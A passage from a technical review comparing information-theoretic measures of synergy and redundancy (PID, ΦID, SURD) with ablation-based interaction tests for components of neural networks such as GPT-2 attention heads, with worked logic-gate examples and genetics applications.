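*Reconsidering unique information*, a 2014 paper, proved an early version of this result. The standard counterexample has three sources (two independent fair bits and their XOR) and a target that lists all three. Any two sources determine the third, so each source shares one bit with the other two taken together. This gives three separate bits of redundancy about a target with only two bits of information, so some other atom must be negative to balance the total.

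Liardi and colleagues also prove that no measure can satisfy both Williams and Beer's original requirements and a chain rule for targets, even with only two sources. Under a chain rule, the redundancy about a two-part target would equal the redundancy about one part plus the redundancy about the other once the first is known. Ordinary mutual information follows this rule, but redundancy can't, because learning part of the target can change how the sources are related. For instance, two independent bits become identical once their XOR is known to be 0.

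These conflicts are less severe for a pair of components and a single outcome, but a definition must still be chosen. Liardi and colleagues suggest starting from the question being asked, and considering whether independent sources should ever count as redundant and whether a negative atom would make sense. The data narrow the choice further, since some measures are defined only for discrete variables and others only for Gaussian ones. A report should also give the three mutual informations and $N$, which don't depend on the definition chosen. The decomposition quickly becomes unwieldy with more sources, growing from 4 atoms for two sources to 18 for three and 166 for four.

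### Decomposing a time series

A PID has one target, but in a system that changes over time, the past of several parts affects the future of several parts. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to this case. For two variables, it decomposes the mutual information between the pair's present state and its next state. Information can be redundant, unique to the first variable, unique to the second or synergistic now, and it can take any of these forms at the next step. This gives 16 atoms, each describing a transition such as "synergistic now, unique to the first variable next".

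Information theory and an ordinary PID together give 15 equations for the 16 atoms, so one quantity is again undetermined. The researcher has to choose a measure of "double redundancy", the information that both variables share now and still share at the next step. *DIPHINE* (2026), which estimates the atoms with a neural network, uses an extension of minimum mutual information for this measure.

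Mediano and colleagues use three two-bit systems to show what the extra detail can reveal. In all three, the whole predicts its next state better than the parts predict theirs, by exactly 1 bit.

| System | How the bits change | Change in the information |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | The second bit takes the first bit's old value | Unique to the first, then unique to the second |
| Downward XOR | The first bit becomes the XOR of both old bits | Synergistic, then unique to the first |
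| Parity-preserving | Both bits are redrawn at random, but their XOR stays the same | Synergistic, then still synergistic |

A single score for integration would not distinguish these systems. The method also groups the atoms into modes with causal-sounding names, such as "transfer" and "downward causation", but the calculation uses only the statistics of the recorded states.

### Small systems with known answers

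The simplest way to compare $N$ with $E$ is to calculate both for systems with known rules. In the table below, A and B are independent fair bits, except in the copied-bit system. For $E$, both bits start at 1, ablation sets a bit to 0, and the outcome is the output itself.

| Output | Bits from A | Bits from B | Bits from both | $N$ | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.189 | −1 |
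| A OR B | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.189 | +1 |
| A + B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, where B is a copy of A | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| A XOR B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +2 |

For A + B, the output is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. Once A is known, only B is uncertain, which leaves 1 bit. Each source therefore provides half a bit. In the copied-bit system, either source determines the output, so the only solution without negative atoms is one bit of redundancy, with all other atoms zero. As with the replaceable pairs in Tomaszewski's networks, only the loss of A does damage, so $E$ is zero.

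XOR is the only one of these systems for which both methods give a clear interaction. Even for XOR, the sign of $E$ can't be predicted from the one bit of synergy. $E$ is −1/2 when we use the coin-flip ablation from the earlier three-way XOR example and measure the probability of the right answer.

### Recorded states and set states

In the copied-bit system, A and B are always equal in the recordings. This leaves open what the output would be if they differed, which is exactly what a single ablation tests. Four different networks would produce the same recordings:

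| What the network computes | $R$ | $E$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 0 |
| (A + B)/2 | 1 bit | 0 |
| A OR B | 1 bit | +1 |
| A AND B | 1 bit | −1 |

One bit of redundancy is therefore compatible with backup, serial dependence or no interaction. No other formula applied to the same recordings could distinguish them, because the recordings are identical in all three cases. Jansma argues more generally in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) that a measure of causation has to be interventional, because the joint distribution alone doesn't determine the effect of an intervention.

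High redundancy between two attention heads, A and B, doesn't guarantee that ablating one of them will have limited effect. If the output depends only on A, ablating A does as much damage as ablating both, even when the redundancy is complete. Mechanistic Validity's *A08 — Partial Information Decomposition*, the documentation for an interpretability tool, follows a common interpretation in treating high redundancy as a backup structure and predicting that ablating one head will have limited effect. Redundancy makes backup possible, since B has the information needed to stand in for A, but it doesn't show that any later component would use B.

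Components of a language model often have correlated activity because they all process the same text. Another way to write net synergy, given in *Genetic Association Studies*, shows how this affects the result:

$$N = I(A;B \mid Y) - I(A;B).$$

The last term is the mutual information between the sources, which $N$ subtracts in full. Two heads that both respond to a repeated name share information whether or not the network combines their outputs, which lowers $N$. $E$ has no such term because the experimenter sets the two components separately.

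The other term explains the positive $N$ for A + B. The two bits are independent, so $I(A;B)$ is zero. But the sum is 1 half the time, and when it is known to be 1, A determines B. A then gives 1 bit of information about B in half of the cases, so $N$ is 0.5 bits, even though the network only adds.

### How often each state occurs

Mutual information is an average over the recorded inputs, so it changes with the mixture of inputs even if the network stays the same. Suppose A and B are still independent but each is 1 on 90% of inputs. The information from both sources falls to 0.701 bits for the AND switch and 0.081 bits for the OR switch, and $N$ falls to 0.143 and 0.013 respectively. The values for the OR switch are so low because its output is 1 on 99% of inputs, which leaves little to predict.

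The average of $E$ over inputs also depends on how the inputs are distributed. Setting a bit to 0 does nothing if it is already 0, so only inputs on which both bits are 1 contribute. With fair bits, the average $E$ is +0.25 for OR and −0.25 for AND. When each bit is 1 on 90% of inputs, the averages are +0.81 and −0.81. For the OR switch, $E$ more than triples while $N$ falls nearly to zero. A pair of backups that are almost always active is easy to miss in recordings, even though removing both would change the output from 1 to 0 on most inputs.

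### Direction and units

Swapping 0 and 1 in the output of a switch reverses the sign of $E$ but leaves every mutual information unchanged, because someone who can predict the original output can predict the swapped one equally well.

This is why AND and OR have the same profile. Swapping 0 and 1 in both inputs and the output turns an AND switch into an OR switch. If the inputs are independent fair bits, it also turns the recordings of one into the recordings of the other. Liardi and colleagues found that all 19 PID measures they examined give the same result after such a renaming, so none of them can distinguish AND from OR with these inputs.

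Recordings themselves can preserve direction if the researcher keeps track of which value means "on". Jansma (2022), in *Higher-Order Interactions and their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence Beyond Shannon-Information*, defines interactions from the logarithms of the probabilities of particular states, without averaging them into entropies. For two inputs and an output that is occasionally wrong, let $L_{ab}$ be the log-odds that the output is 1 when A is $a$ and B is $b$. Written out, the three-way interaction is

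$$L_{11} - L_{10} - L_{01} + L_{00}.$$

This is $-E$ on the log-odds scale, computed from observed frequencies instead of ablations. It is positive for AND, negative for OR, and twice as strong for XOR as for AND or OR if all three switches are equally noisy. It requires all four input combinations to occur, so it is undefined for copied bits, where two of them never do. It equals the causal quantity only if nothing else in the network influences both the components and the outcome.

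Informational measures also don't capture the size of an effect. If a switch outputs 1,000 instead of 1, $E$ is 1,000 times larger, but the mutual informations are the same. A researcher therefore can't tell from a number of bits how far the logit difference will fall.

Changing the relative size of two effects can change $N$ even when the effects still add. If the output is A + 2B instead of A + B, the four pairs of inputs give four different outputs. Each source provides 1 bit, both together provide 2, and $N$ drops from 0.5 to zero. The network adds in both cases, so $E$ is zero in both. A + B has synergy because two different pairs of inputs give the same total.

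### Informational synergy in genetics

Some geneticists measure epistasis using information theory. Because they can't knock out pairs of genes in people, they compare the genomes of patients with those of healthy controls. Fang, Wang and colleagues analysed six such data sets in *Construction and Functional Analysis of Human Genetic Interaction Networks* (2011). For each pair of SNPs (single positions in the genome where people differ), they calculated $N$ with disease status as the target and divided it by the entropy of disease status. They interpreted a value of 0.2 to mean that the pair provides 20% more information about the disease than the two SNPs provide separately.

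They describe positive values as effects beyond the additive, but additivity in bits differs from additivity in risk. Suppose that two variants are independent, each occurs in half the population, and each raises the risk of a disease by 50 percentage points from a baseline of zero. The risks add exactly, so people with both variants always become ill. Each variant alone provides 0.189 bits of information about the disease and both together provide 0.5, so $N$ is 0.12. A study using this measure would report epistasis, while an experiment comparing risks would find an $E$ of zero.

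Correlated sources are also a familiar problem in this field. Neighbouring SNPs are often inherited together, and *The genetic component of human longevity* notes that highly correlated SNPs typically have negative synergy. The correlation also makes one real interaction look like many, because the neighbours of two interacting SNPs appear to interact too. Fang and colleagues dealt with this by merging similar SNPs on a chromosome into blocks and keeping only the largest synergy between each pair of blocks. *Information Theory in Computational Biology* describes another approach, which subtracts the mutual information between two SNPs in the controls from their mutual information in the patients. The correlation in the controls is roughly that of the general population, so the difference is more likely to be related to the disease.

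Fang and colleagues call a pair with beyond-additive effects a positive interaction, the reverse of the usual sign in yeast genetics.

### What recordings offer that ablations do not

Since nothing is ablated, the results reflect only states that the network reaches by itself, and there is no need to choose between zero, mean and resample ablation. The interaction between the two DNABERT-2 rows appeared mostly near complete removal, but recordings could at least show whether the rows carry related information in ordinary use.

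Recordings also take little compute. A single pass over 1,000 prompts records the activity of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, and a researcher can then calculate $N$ for all 10,296 pairs without running the model again. An epistasis screen needs a joint run over the prompts for each pair.

The target of an informational measure can be anything the researcher can record or label, such as the tense of a sentence or the activity of a later layer. This helps when nobody knows yet what a group of components does. An ablation experiment, by contrast, needs a score that can get worse, such as the logit difference.

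Informational measures can also find content that the network encodes but doesn't use in the current task. If two heads both encode the tense of the verb, and the task is to choose between two names, ablating either or both may not hurt performance. The heads still share up to one bit of information about tense. This shared information is useful to a researcher who wants to know what the model represents, or who suspects that the heads will be important in another task.

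A reasonable way to combine the methods is to use recordings to find pairs with a high $N$ or a high $R$, then run the four-run ablation test on those pairs. The worked systems show that this screen would select components whose effects merely add and could miss backups that are almost always active. Testing some randomly chosen pairs as well would show how many interactions the screen misses.

### Estimating bits from activations

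The probabilities in the worked systems are known, but a researcher has to estimate them from a limited number of inputs. The usual method sorts each component's activity into a few ranges, called bins, and counts how often each combination of bins occurs. The Mechanistic Validity tool uses eight bins by default, each holding an equal share of the data. Two components then have 64 combinations to fill, or 512 if the outcome also has eight bins.

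This method overestimates information when data are sparse. If only one prompt falls into a joint bin, that bin appears to determine the outcome exactly. The example command in the tool's documentation uses 40 prompts, which would leave most of the 64 joint bins with one prompt or none. The error is larger for a pair than for a single component, so it inflates $N$. If two components and the outcome are unrelated, and each fills eight bins evenly, the average $N$ will be about 0.3 bits with 1,000 prompts and about 0.025 bits with 10,000. Researchers can estimate this bias by shuffling the outcomes among the prompts and repeating the calculation, since any information measured after the shuffle is spurious.

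Using fewer bins reduces the bias but can change the result. If a researcher sorts the output of A + B into "zero" and "more than zero", the recordings match those of an OR switch, and $N$ falls from 0.5 to 0.189. Sorting the output into "two" and "less than two" makes the recordings match those of an AND switch.

Very fine bins are also misleading when every prompt produces a slightly different value, because the value then identifies the prompt and therefore the outcome. Every component appears to carry all the information about the outcome, and every pair looks fully redundant. The amount of information measured therefore depends partly on the bin width the researcher chooses.

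Real components also produce many numbers at once. An attention head in GPT-2 small outputs 64 numbers at each position, and even two bins per number would give $2^{64}$ combinations, far more than any data set could fill. Researchers therefore summarise the output as one or a few numbers, such as its length or its projection onto a chosen direction, and lose the information the summary omits. An ablation removes the head's whole output, so it doesn't require a summary.

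Another option is to assume that the variables are jointly Gaussian, in which case correlations are enough to calculate mutual information. That would miss XOR completely, because with fair bits neither input is correlated with the output or with the other input. *Discovering Pair-wise Synergies in Microarray Data* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2016) notes that estimators based on two-way splits, histograms or nearest neighbours all depend on known characteristics of the data or the field. Neural estimators such as *DIPHINE* avoid explicit bins, but their errors are harder to predict. It is sensible to test any estimator first on artificial data with a known answer and the same number of inputs and dimensions as the real data, including one case like XOR and one in which the true information is zero.

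## Testing informational measures by intervention

Researchers can check a measure calculated from recordings by ablating the components that score highest on it. A few studies have done this for informational synergy and redundancy. Other methods use interventions instead of recordings and split the results into redundant, unique and synergistic parts.

### A synergistic core in language models

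Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, studied open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, plus DeepSeek V2 Lite. They gave each model 60 prompts, from grammar corrections to short pieces of fiction, and had it write 100 tokens per prompt. At every token they recorded the length of each attention head's output vector. For DeepSeek, whose layers contain many small subnetworks called experts, they recorded experts instead of heads.

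They then applied integrated information decomposition to every pair of heads. The synergy score measures information that a pair carries only jointly at one token and still carries only jointly at the next. The redundancy score does the same for information that both heads share. They averaged each head's scores over all its partners, ranked the heads on both scores, and subtracted one rank from the other. Heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers were the most redundant. In Pythia-1B, which has saved copies from different stages of training, this pattern was absent at first and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

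The researchers next removed heads cumulatively, starting with the most synergistic, and measured the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. In all four models they tested, this changed the predictions more than removing heads in five random orders. They also added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25% of heads and tested the models on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most with noise in the synergistic heads, less with noise in random heads, and least with noise in the most redundant heads. The paper plots these results but doesn't state effect sizes in its text.

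The paper does give effect sizes for a training experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in which the researchers updated only half of the heads. With reinforcement learning, training the most synergistic half gave higher MATH accuracy than training a random half (by about 1.4 standard deviations across runs) or the most redundant half (by about 5.0). Each condition had five runs. With supervised training on worked solutions, the three choices of heads did not differ significantly.

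The main weakness of the ablation experiments is that synergy is confounded with depth. A random order spreads removals over the whole model, while the synergistic order concentrates them in the middle layers, so the extra damage could come from losing many heads at similar depths. Huang's control for single heads, which uses random sets with the same number of heads from each layer, would separate the effect of synergy from that of depth. Depth does not obviously explain why removing the redundant heads does little damage, though. In GPT-2 small, Huang found that the heads whose removal did the most damage were in the first two layers, and heads in those layers would belong to the redundant group in these models.

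The scores also have little to do with the task. The target of the decomposition is the pair's own next state, so a high score means that the two heads' output lengths together help predict their next output lengths, not that the heads jointly determine an answer. Length omits direction, which carries much of a head's content. A head that copies "Mary" on one prompt and "John" on another could write vectors of the same length both times. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that length is a simplification.

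### Importance and interaction

Removing heads ranked by synergy tests whether those heads matter, but not whether the pairs that score as synergistic are non-additive. Suppose that removing ten heads lowers the logit difference by 2.0. Each head could contribute 0.2 independently, or each could contribute 0.05 alone, with interactions among the 45 pairs contributing the other 1.5. Only single and pairwise ablations would distinguish these cases. The shape of a cumulative curve doesn't help when the outcome is KL divergence, because even independent heads look super-additive on that measure if they push the output in the same direction.

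Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did not make the four-run comparison for any pair. Neither did Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) in an earlier study with a similar design, *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*. They trained small networks, with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, on two tasks: copying the first of two input bits and computing their XOR. They calculated each neuron's average synergy with the other neurons in its layer, then silenced neurons one after another, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. Removing synergistic neurons did more damage, especially on XOR, which requires the network to combine both bits.

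Proca and colleagues explain this by the fragility of synergy, since removing one neuron destroys all the information it carries jointly with others, whereas redundant information survives in other neurons. Neither study tested what this explanation predicts about $E$. If losing either member of a synergistic pair destroys their joint contribution, losing the second does no further damage to it, so the pair should be sub-additive. Pairs that hold redundant information should be super-additive if the network can use either copy.

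A third study related information to ablation damage more directly. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, defined relay information as the information about the input that reaches the output through a chosen set of neurons. If $Y_R$ is that set and $Y_0$ is the rest of the hidden layer, it is

$$I_R = I(X_{\text{in}};X_{\text{out}};Y_R \mid Y_0),$$

the information that the image's label, the network's answer and the chosen neurons all share, given the state of the other neurons. They calculated it for two networks that classify handwritten digits, each with 20 hidden neurons. One was an ordinary network. The other was a control made by joining ten separately trained networks, each with two hidden neurons and one digit to recognise, so the researchers knew which neurons did what.

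They then zeroed the neurons in each set and compared the damage with the set's relay information after adjusting for set size, since larger sets tend to have more of both. Relay information explained at least 75% of the variance in damage in the control network and at least 45% in the ordinary one. This is good evidence that relay information tracks importance, particularly when each function has its own neurons, but it leaves up to 55% of the variance unexplained in the ordinary network, which resembles the networks people train.

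The knockouts covered sets of many sizes, so the raw results probably include the damage from single and joint knockouts needed to calculate $E$, but the paper reports only the regression. Adami had already made that comparison on digital organisms.

### Does redundancy predict compensation?

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues interpret the small effect of disturbing redundant heads as a sign of robustness, which redundancy is supposed to provide. But disturbing heads that the task doesn't need would also do little damage, and two such heads can be highly redundant simply because they respond to the same features of the text. Disturbing all the redundant heads together should distinguish the two explanations. If the heads back each other up, this should do much more damage than disturbing them separately, but if the task doesn't need them, it should still do almost none.

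The noise experiment makes the backup explanation harder to defend, because disturbing many redundant heads at once should have revealed whether they were backups for each other. Any compensation must have come from heads outside the group, or from heads inside it that still worked well enough despite the noise.

The strongest evidence for the claim comes from dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step. Proca and colleagues found that dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers and let the networks tolerate more removals. With dropout, the copying networks kept working until more than half their neurons were removed. However, dropout trains a network to work with neurons missing, so it could increase both redundancy and tolerance without the redundant pairs being what compensates for the missing neurons. The XOR networks remained sensitive to the loss of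 synergistic neurons even after training with dropout.

Hintze and Adami claim more cautiously that disturbing part of a redundant set need not disrupt the function. In their ordinary network, many neurons that relayed information were not individually essential for relaying it. They tested this by leaving a neuron out of the calculation and seeing how much relay information remained in the rest of the set. The network itself stayed intact, so the result shows that the information exists elsewhere, but not whether the output would use it.

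A backup can also exist without any redundancy in the recordings. Suppose head B outputs zero whenever an earlier head A is working, and performs A's entire function when A is removed. B's output is constant in every recording, so it carries no information and its redundancy with A is zero. Yet removing either head alone does no damage, and removing both eliminates that function, so $E$ is positive.

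None of these three studies tested the claim directly. A direct test would measure redundancy and $E$ for the same sample of pairs and compare pairs with similar single damages and depths. If redundancy predicts compensation, $E$ should rise with redundancy.

### Causes from observation

Some researchers defend the use of recordings for causal questions. Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán (2024), in *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components*, propose a method called SURD, which asks how much the past of each variable reduces uncertainty about the future of a target $Y$. For two sources, it splits the target's entropy into

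$$H(Y^+) = R + U_A + U_B + S + \text{leak},$$

where $Y^+$ is the target's future value and the leak is the uncertainty that the recorded variables do not explain.

"Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components" accepts that intervention is the most intuitive way to define a cause. But intervention requires altering the system and repeating the experiment, which can be expensive, unethical or, as with the 2008 stock market, impossible. It may also push a system out of its natural state and so change what it was supposed to measure. The paper tests its method, SURD, on 17 cases with known dependencies, including predator–prey models and turbulent flows. SURD's results were judged to agree with those dependencies in all 17 cases, compared with 14 for conditional transfer entropy, the best of the four established methods tested.

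Jansma's objection to purely observational measures applies to SURD. He also objects that SURD leaves out some forms of redundancy, such as information available either from A and B together or from C alone. With four sources, SURD has 26 terms besides the leak, while the full decomposition has 166. This second objection doesn't affect a pair of components, because both methods then have the same four parts.

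The first objection does apply to pairs. Suppose an early head detects a repeated name, and both head A and a later part of the network read its output. If the early head is not among the recorded variables, A's activity predicts the answer and SURD counts A as a cause, even if nothing reads A's output, so ablating A would change nothing. The leak measures only how much remains unexplained, so it cannot show whether the explained part is spurious.

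SURD's case is strong for weather or economic data but much weaker for a neural network, which researchers can easily copy and rerun. The concern about unnatural states still applies to networks, since some results appear only under full zero ablation.

### Decomposing the effects of interventions

Jansma keeps the structure of a partial information decomposition but replaces bits of information with the size of an intervention's effect. For a set of variables $X$ and an outcome $Y$, the basic quantity is

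$$m_X = \max_{x,x'}\left(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X=x)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X=x')]\right),$$

the largest change in the average outcome that anyone can produce by setting $X$ to one value instead of another. The notation $do$ means that an experimenter sets the value. For two variables, the redundant part is the smaller of the two single effects, and the other parts follow:

$$R = \min(m_A, m_B), \qquad U_A = m_A - R, \qquad U_B = m_B - R, \qquad S = m_{AB} - \max(m_A, m_B).$$

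The difference between synergy and redundancy is therefore $S - R = m_{AB} - m_A - m_B$. If the effects are the damages from ablation, this difference equals $E$.

The labels then mean the reverse of what one might expect. A pair of backups has damages of 0, 0 and 1, which gives a synergy of 1 and no redundancy, because only a joint intervention changes the outcome. An AND switch has damages of 1, 1 and 1, which gives a redundancy of 1, because either ablation is enough to break it. The minimum rule also has the familiar defect of assigning both redundancy and synergy to effects that simply add. Two components that each add 1 to the outcome have damages of 1, 1 and 2, so $R$ and $S$ are both 1.

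Jansma's examples use the maximum effect instead of damage from an intact state. For an OR switch whose inputs are each 1 with probability $p$, changing one input changes the output only when the other is 0, so $m_A = 1-p$, $R = 1-p$ and $S = p$. For AND, the values of $R$ and $S$ swap. At $p = 1/2$ the two switches have the same decomposition. As $p$ approaches 1, both inputs are nearly always on, as in an intact network, and $S - R$ approaches $E$, which is +1 for OR and −1 for AND. $S - R$ does not match $E$ in this way for XOR, because taking the maximum discards the direction of each effect.

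He also decomposed the output of a version of the language model DistilBERT that rates the sentiment of a sentence. His interventions added words to openings such as "this movie is", and he measured the change in the model's score for positive sentiment. Adding "horribly bad" had a strongly negative redundant effect, since either word alone makes the sentence negative. For "really bad", the effect was unique to "bad". Adding "not bad" had a negative redundant effect and a large positive synergistic effect.

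In an invented example, "not" lowers the score by 2, "bad" lowers it by 3, and "not bad" raises it by 1. The decomposition keeps the signs of the effects here, so the redundant part is −2, the part unique to "bad" is −1, and the synergy is +4, which sum to the joint effect of +1. This experiment compares four runs: the opening alone, the opening with each word separately, and the opening with both. It tests interactions between words in the input but does not identify interacting components inside the model.

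With one fixed ablation, the method needs no more runs than $E$ for a pair of components. Searching for the settings with the largest effect takes far more runs, since an attention head's output vector can vary continuously. Jansma puts the practical limit at about five variables, because the number of parts grows so quickly.

### Information under random settings

Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, keep mutual information but change where the data come from. The experimenter sets the sources independently and at random, with every state equally likely, and measures how much information they then carry about the target. This quantity is called effective information, $EI$. Since the sources are now independent, the method sets redundancy to zero, each source's unique part is its own effective information, and the rest is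 synergy:

$$S = EI(A,B \to Y) - EI(A \to Y) - EI(B \to Y).$$

This quantity is net synergy measured under random interventions. Yang, Wang and Zhang infer that there is no redundancy from the fact that the sources are independent, but whether this follows depends on how redundancy is defined. Under Williams and Beer's definition, an AND gate with independent inputs has 0.311 bits of redundancy.

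Setting A and B independently at random solves the problem of copied bits, because B then provides no information about the output of a network that uses only A. But the method still can't distinguish backup from serial dependence, because OR and AND have the same synergy. In discrete systems the synergy is never negative, so it can't represent the difference in sign between the two.

The researchers applied the method to a trained network that forecasts air quality in Hangzhou 12 hours ahead. They intervened on its inputs, the levels of ozone and fine particles at different monitoring stations, and found some synergy between the two pollutants. They note that this synergy is in the forecasting network and may not exist in the atmosphere.

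Applying the method to attention heads would be harder. The experimenter would have to choose a range of values for each head, and sampling uniformly from that range would mostly produce combinations that never occur on real text. Estimating the information would also take many runs per pair of heads. With continuous variables, the synergy is no longer guaranteed to be non-negative.

### Profiles from masked inference

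The unique, redundant and synergistic profile that Aghilar and colleagues propose stays closest to ablation. Let $L(C)$ be the average loss when the model keeps the components in set $C$ and receives replacement values for the others under study. Restoring component $i$ reduces the loss by

$$G_i(C) = L(C) - L(C \cup \{i\}).$$

They calculate this gain for every possible $C$ and summarise it with the smallest gain, the largest gain, and the gain $\pi_i = G_i(\emptyset)$ when all the other components under study are ablated:

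$$U_i = \min_C G_i(C), \qquad R_i = \pi_i - U_i, \qquad S_i = \max_C G_i(C) - \pi_i.$$

$R_i$ and $S_i$ sum to the full range of the component's effect. Both are zero only if that effect is the same no matter which other components are missing, which means the component interacts with none of them.

For a pair, they measure how much restoring $j$ first changes the gain from restoring $i$:

$$\Delta_{ij}(C) = G_i(C \cup \{j\}) - G_i(C).$$

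Each gain is a difference between two losses, so this takes four runs. These are the runs of an epistasis test in which every component outside $C$, apart from $i$ and $j$, is already ablated. For that background, $\Delta_{ij} = -E_{ij}$. The pair's synergy is the largest positive value of $\Delta_{ij}$ over all backgrounds, and its redundancy is the largest positive value of $-\Delta_{ij}$. Synergy here therefore corresponds to negative $E$, the pattern of serial dependence, and redundancy to positive $E$, the pattern of backup.

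The table shows the results of the three interventional methods on four simple networks. In each network, both components start at 1 and ablation sets them to 0. For masked inference, the loss is how far the output falls below the intact output.

| Output | $E$ | Jansma's method on damages | Synergy in effective information | Masked-inference profile of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | $R=0$, $S=0$ | 0 bits | $R=0$, $S=0$ |
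| A + B | 0 | $R=1$, $S=1$ | 0.5 bits | $R=0$, $S=0$ |
| A OR B | +1 | $R=0$, $S=1$ | 0.189 bits | $R=1$, $S=0$ |
| A AND B | −1 | $R=1$, $S=0$ | 0.189 bits | $R=0$, $S=1$ |

Masked inference and the damage-based version of Jansma's method give different results for OR and AND because masked inference starts with everything ablated and adds components, while the damage-based version starts with everything intact and removes them. When two components back each other up, as in OR, restoring either one restores the function, but destroying it requires ablating both.

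### Ten heads in the IOI circuit

Aghilar and colleagues applied their method to ten heads of GPT-2 small: the three Name Movers, the four S-Inhibition heads, and one head each of the induction, duplicate-token and previous-token types, which help detect the repeated name. They used mean ablation, with averages from sentences containing three different names, and used the negative logit difference as the loss. They measured all 1,024 combinations of ablated and intact heads on five samples of 30 prompts, which gave a four-run comparison for each of the 45 pairs in each of 256 backgrounds.

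The table gives some of their results using the sign convention of $E$. Each figure is the most extreme value across backgrounds, averaged over pairs of that type.

| Types of head | Pairs | Most negative $E$ | Most positive $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-Inhibition | 4 | −0.383 | +0.003 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | −0.282 | 0 |
| Two Name Movers | 3 | −0.272 | +0.165 |
| Duplicate-token and S-Inhibition | 4 | −0.266 | 0 |
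| Two S-Inhibition heads | 6 | −0.200 | +0.039 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0 | +0.226 |

The strongest synergy, 0.383, is between the induction head and the S-Inhibition heads. This fits the known order of the circuit, in which the S-Inhibition heads use what the earlier heads detect. It also agrees with Vaidvanathan and colleagues, who found a negative $E$ for all 36 such pairs using a different kind of ablation. The only pair type in the table with purely positive $E$ is the duplicate-token heads with the induction heads, which could be alternative ways of detecting the repeated name.

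The paper's descriptions don't always match its numbers. It describes pairs of heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but in the ten-head experiment synergy exceeds redundancy for both Name Mover pairs and S-Inhibition pairs. It also names one pair of an induction head and an S-Inhibition head as the most synergistic, with synergy exceeding redundancy by 0.193, but the four pairs of this type average 0.380. The numbers for whole groups are safer to rely on than the claims about individual pairs.

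The profiles of single heads also need careful interpretation. The Name Mover L9H6 has $U = -1.214$, so restoring it makes the model perform much worse in at least one background. Aghilar and colleagues take this as a sign of backup behaviour, but a backup should be roughly neutral while the main component works and helpful when the main component is removed.

A head's profile also depends on which other heads are in the analysis. When the researchers extended the analysis to all 26 heads in the circuit, the gain from restoring L8H6 alone fell from 0.467 to 0.017, and its synergy rose from 1.348 to 2.568. However, pairs of a Negative Name Mover and an S-Inhibition head were strongly redundant on average in the larger analysis, which corresponds to the positive $E$ that Vaidvanathan and colleagues found in direct tests of all eight such pairs.

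Measuring every combination of ten heads took about 21 minutes on one processor. Testing the same 45 pairs in the intact model alone would take 56 runs per set of prompts instead of 1,024. The extra runs measure how each interaction changes with the state of the other eight heads, but reporting the extremes leaves out most of that detail. A synergy of 0.383 could come from a state in which the other eight heads are missing, with little or no interaction in the intact model. Each pair's $E$ in the intact model can be calculated from the 1,024 losses, so reporting it too would require no further runs.
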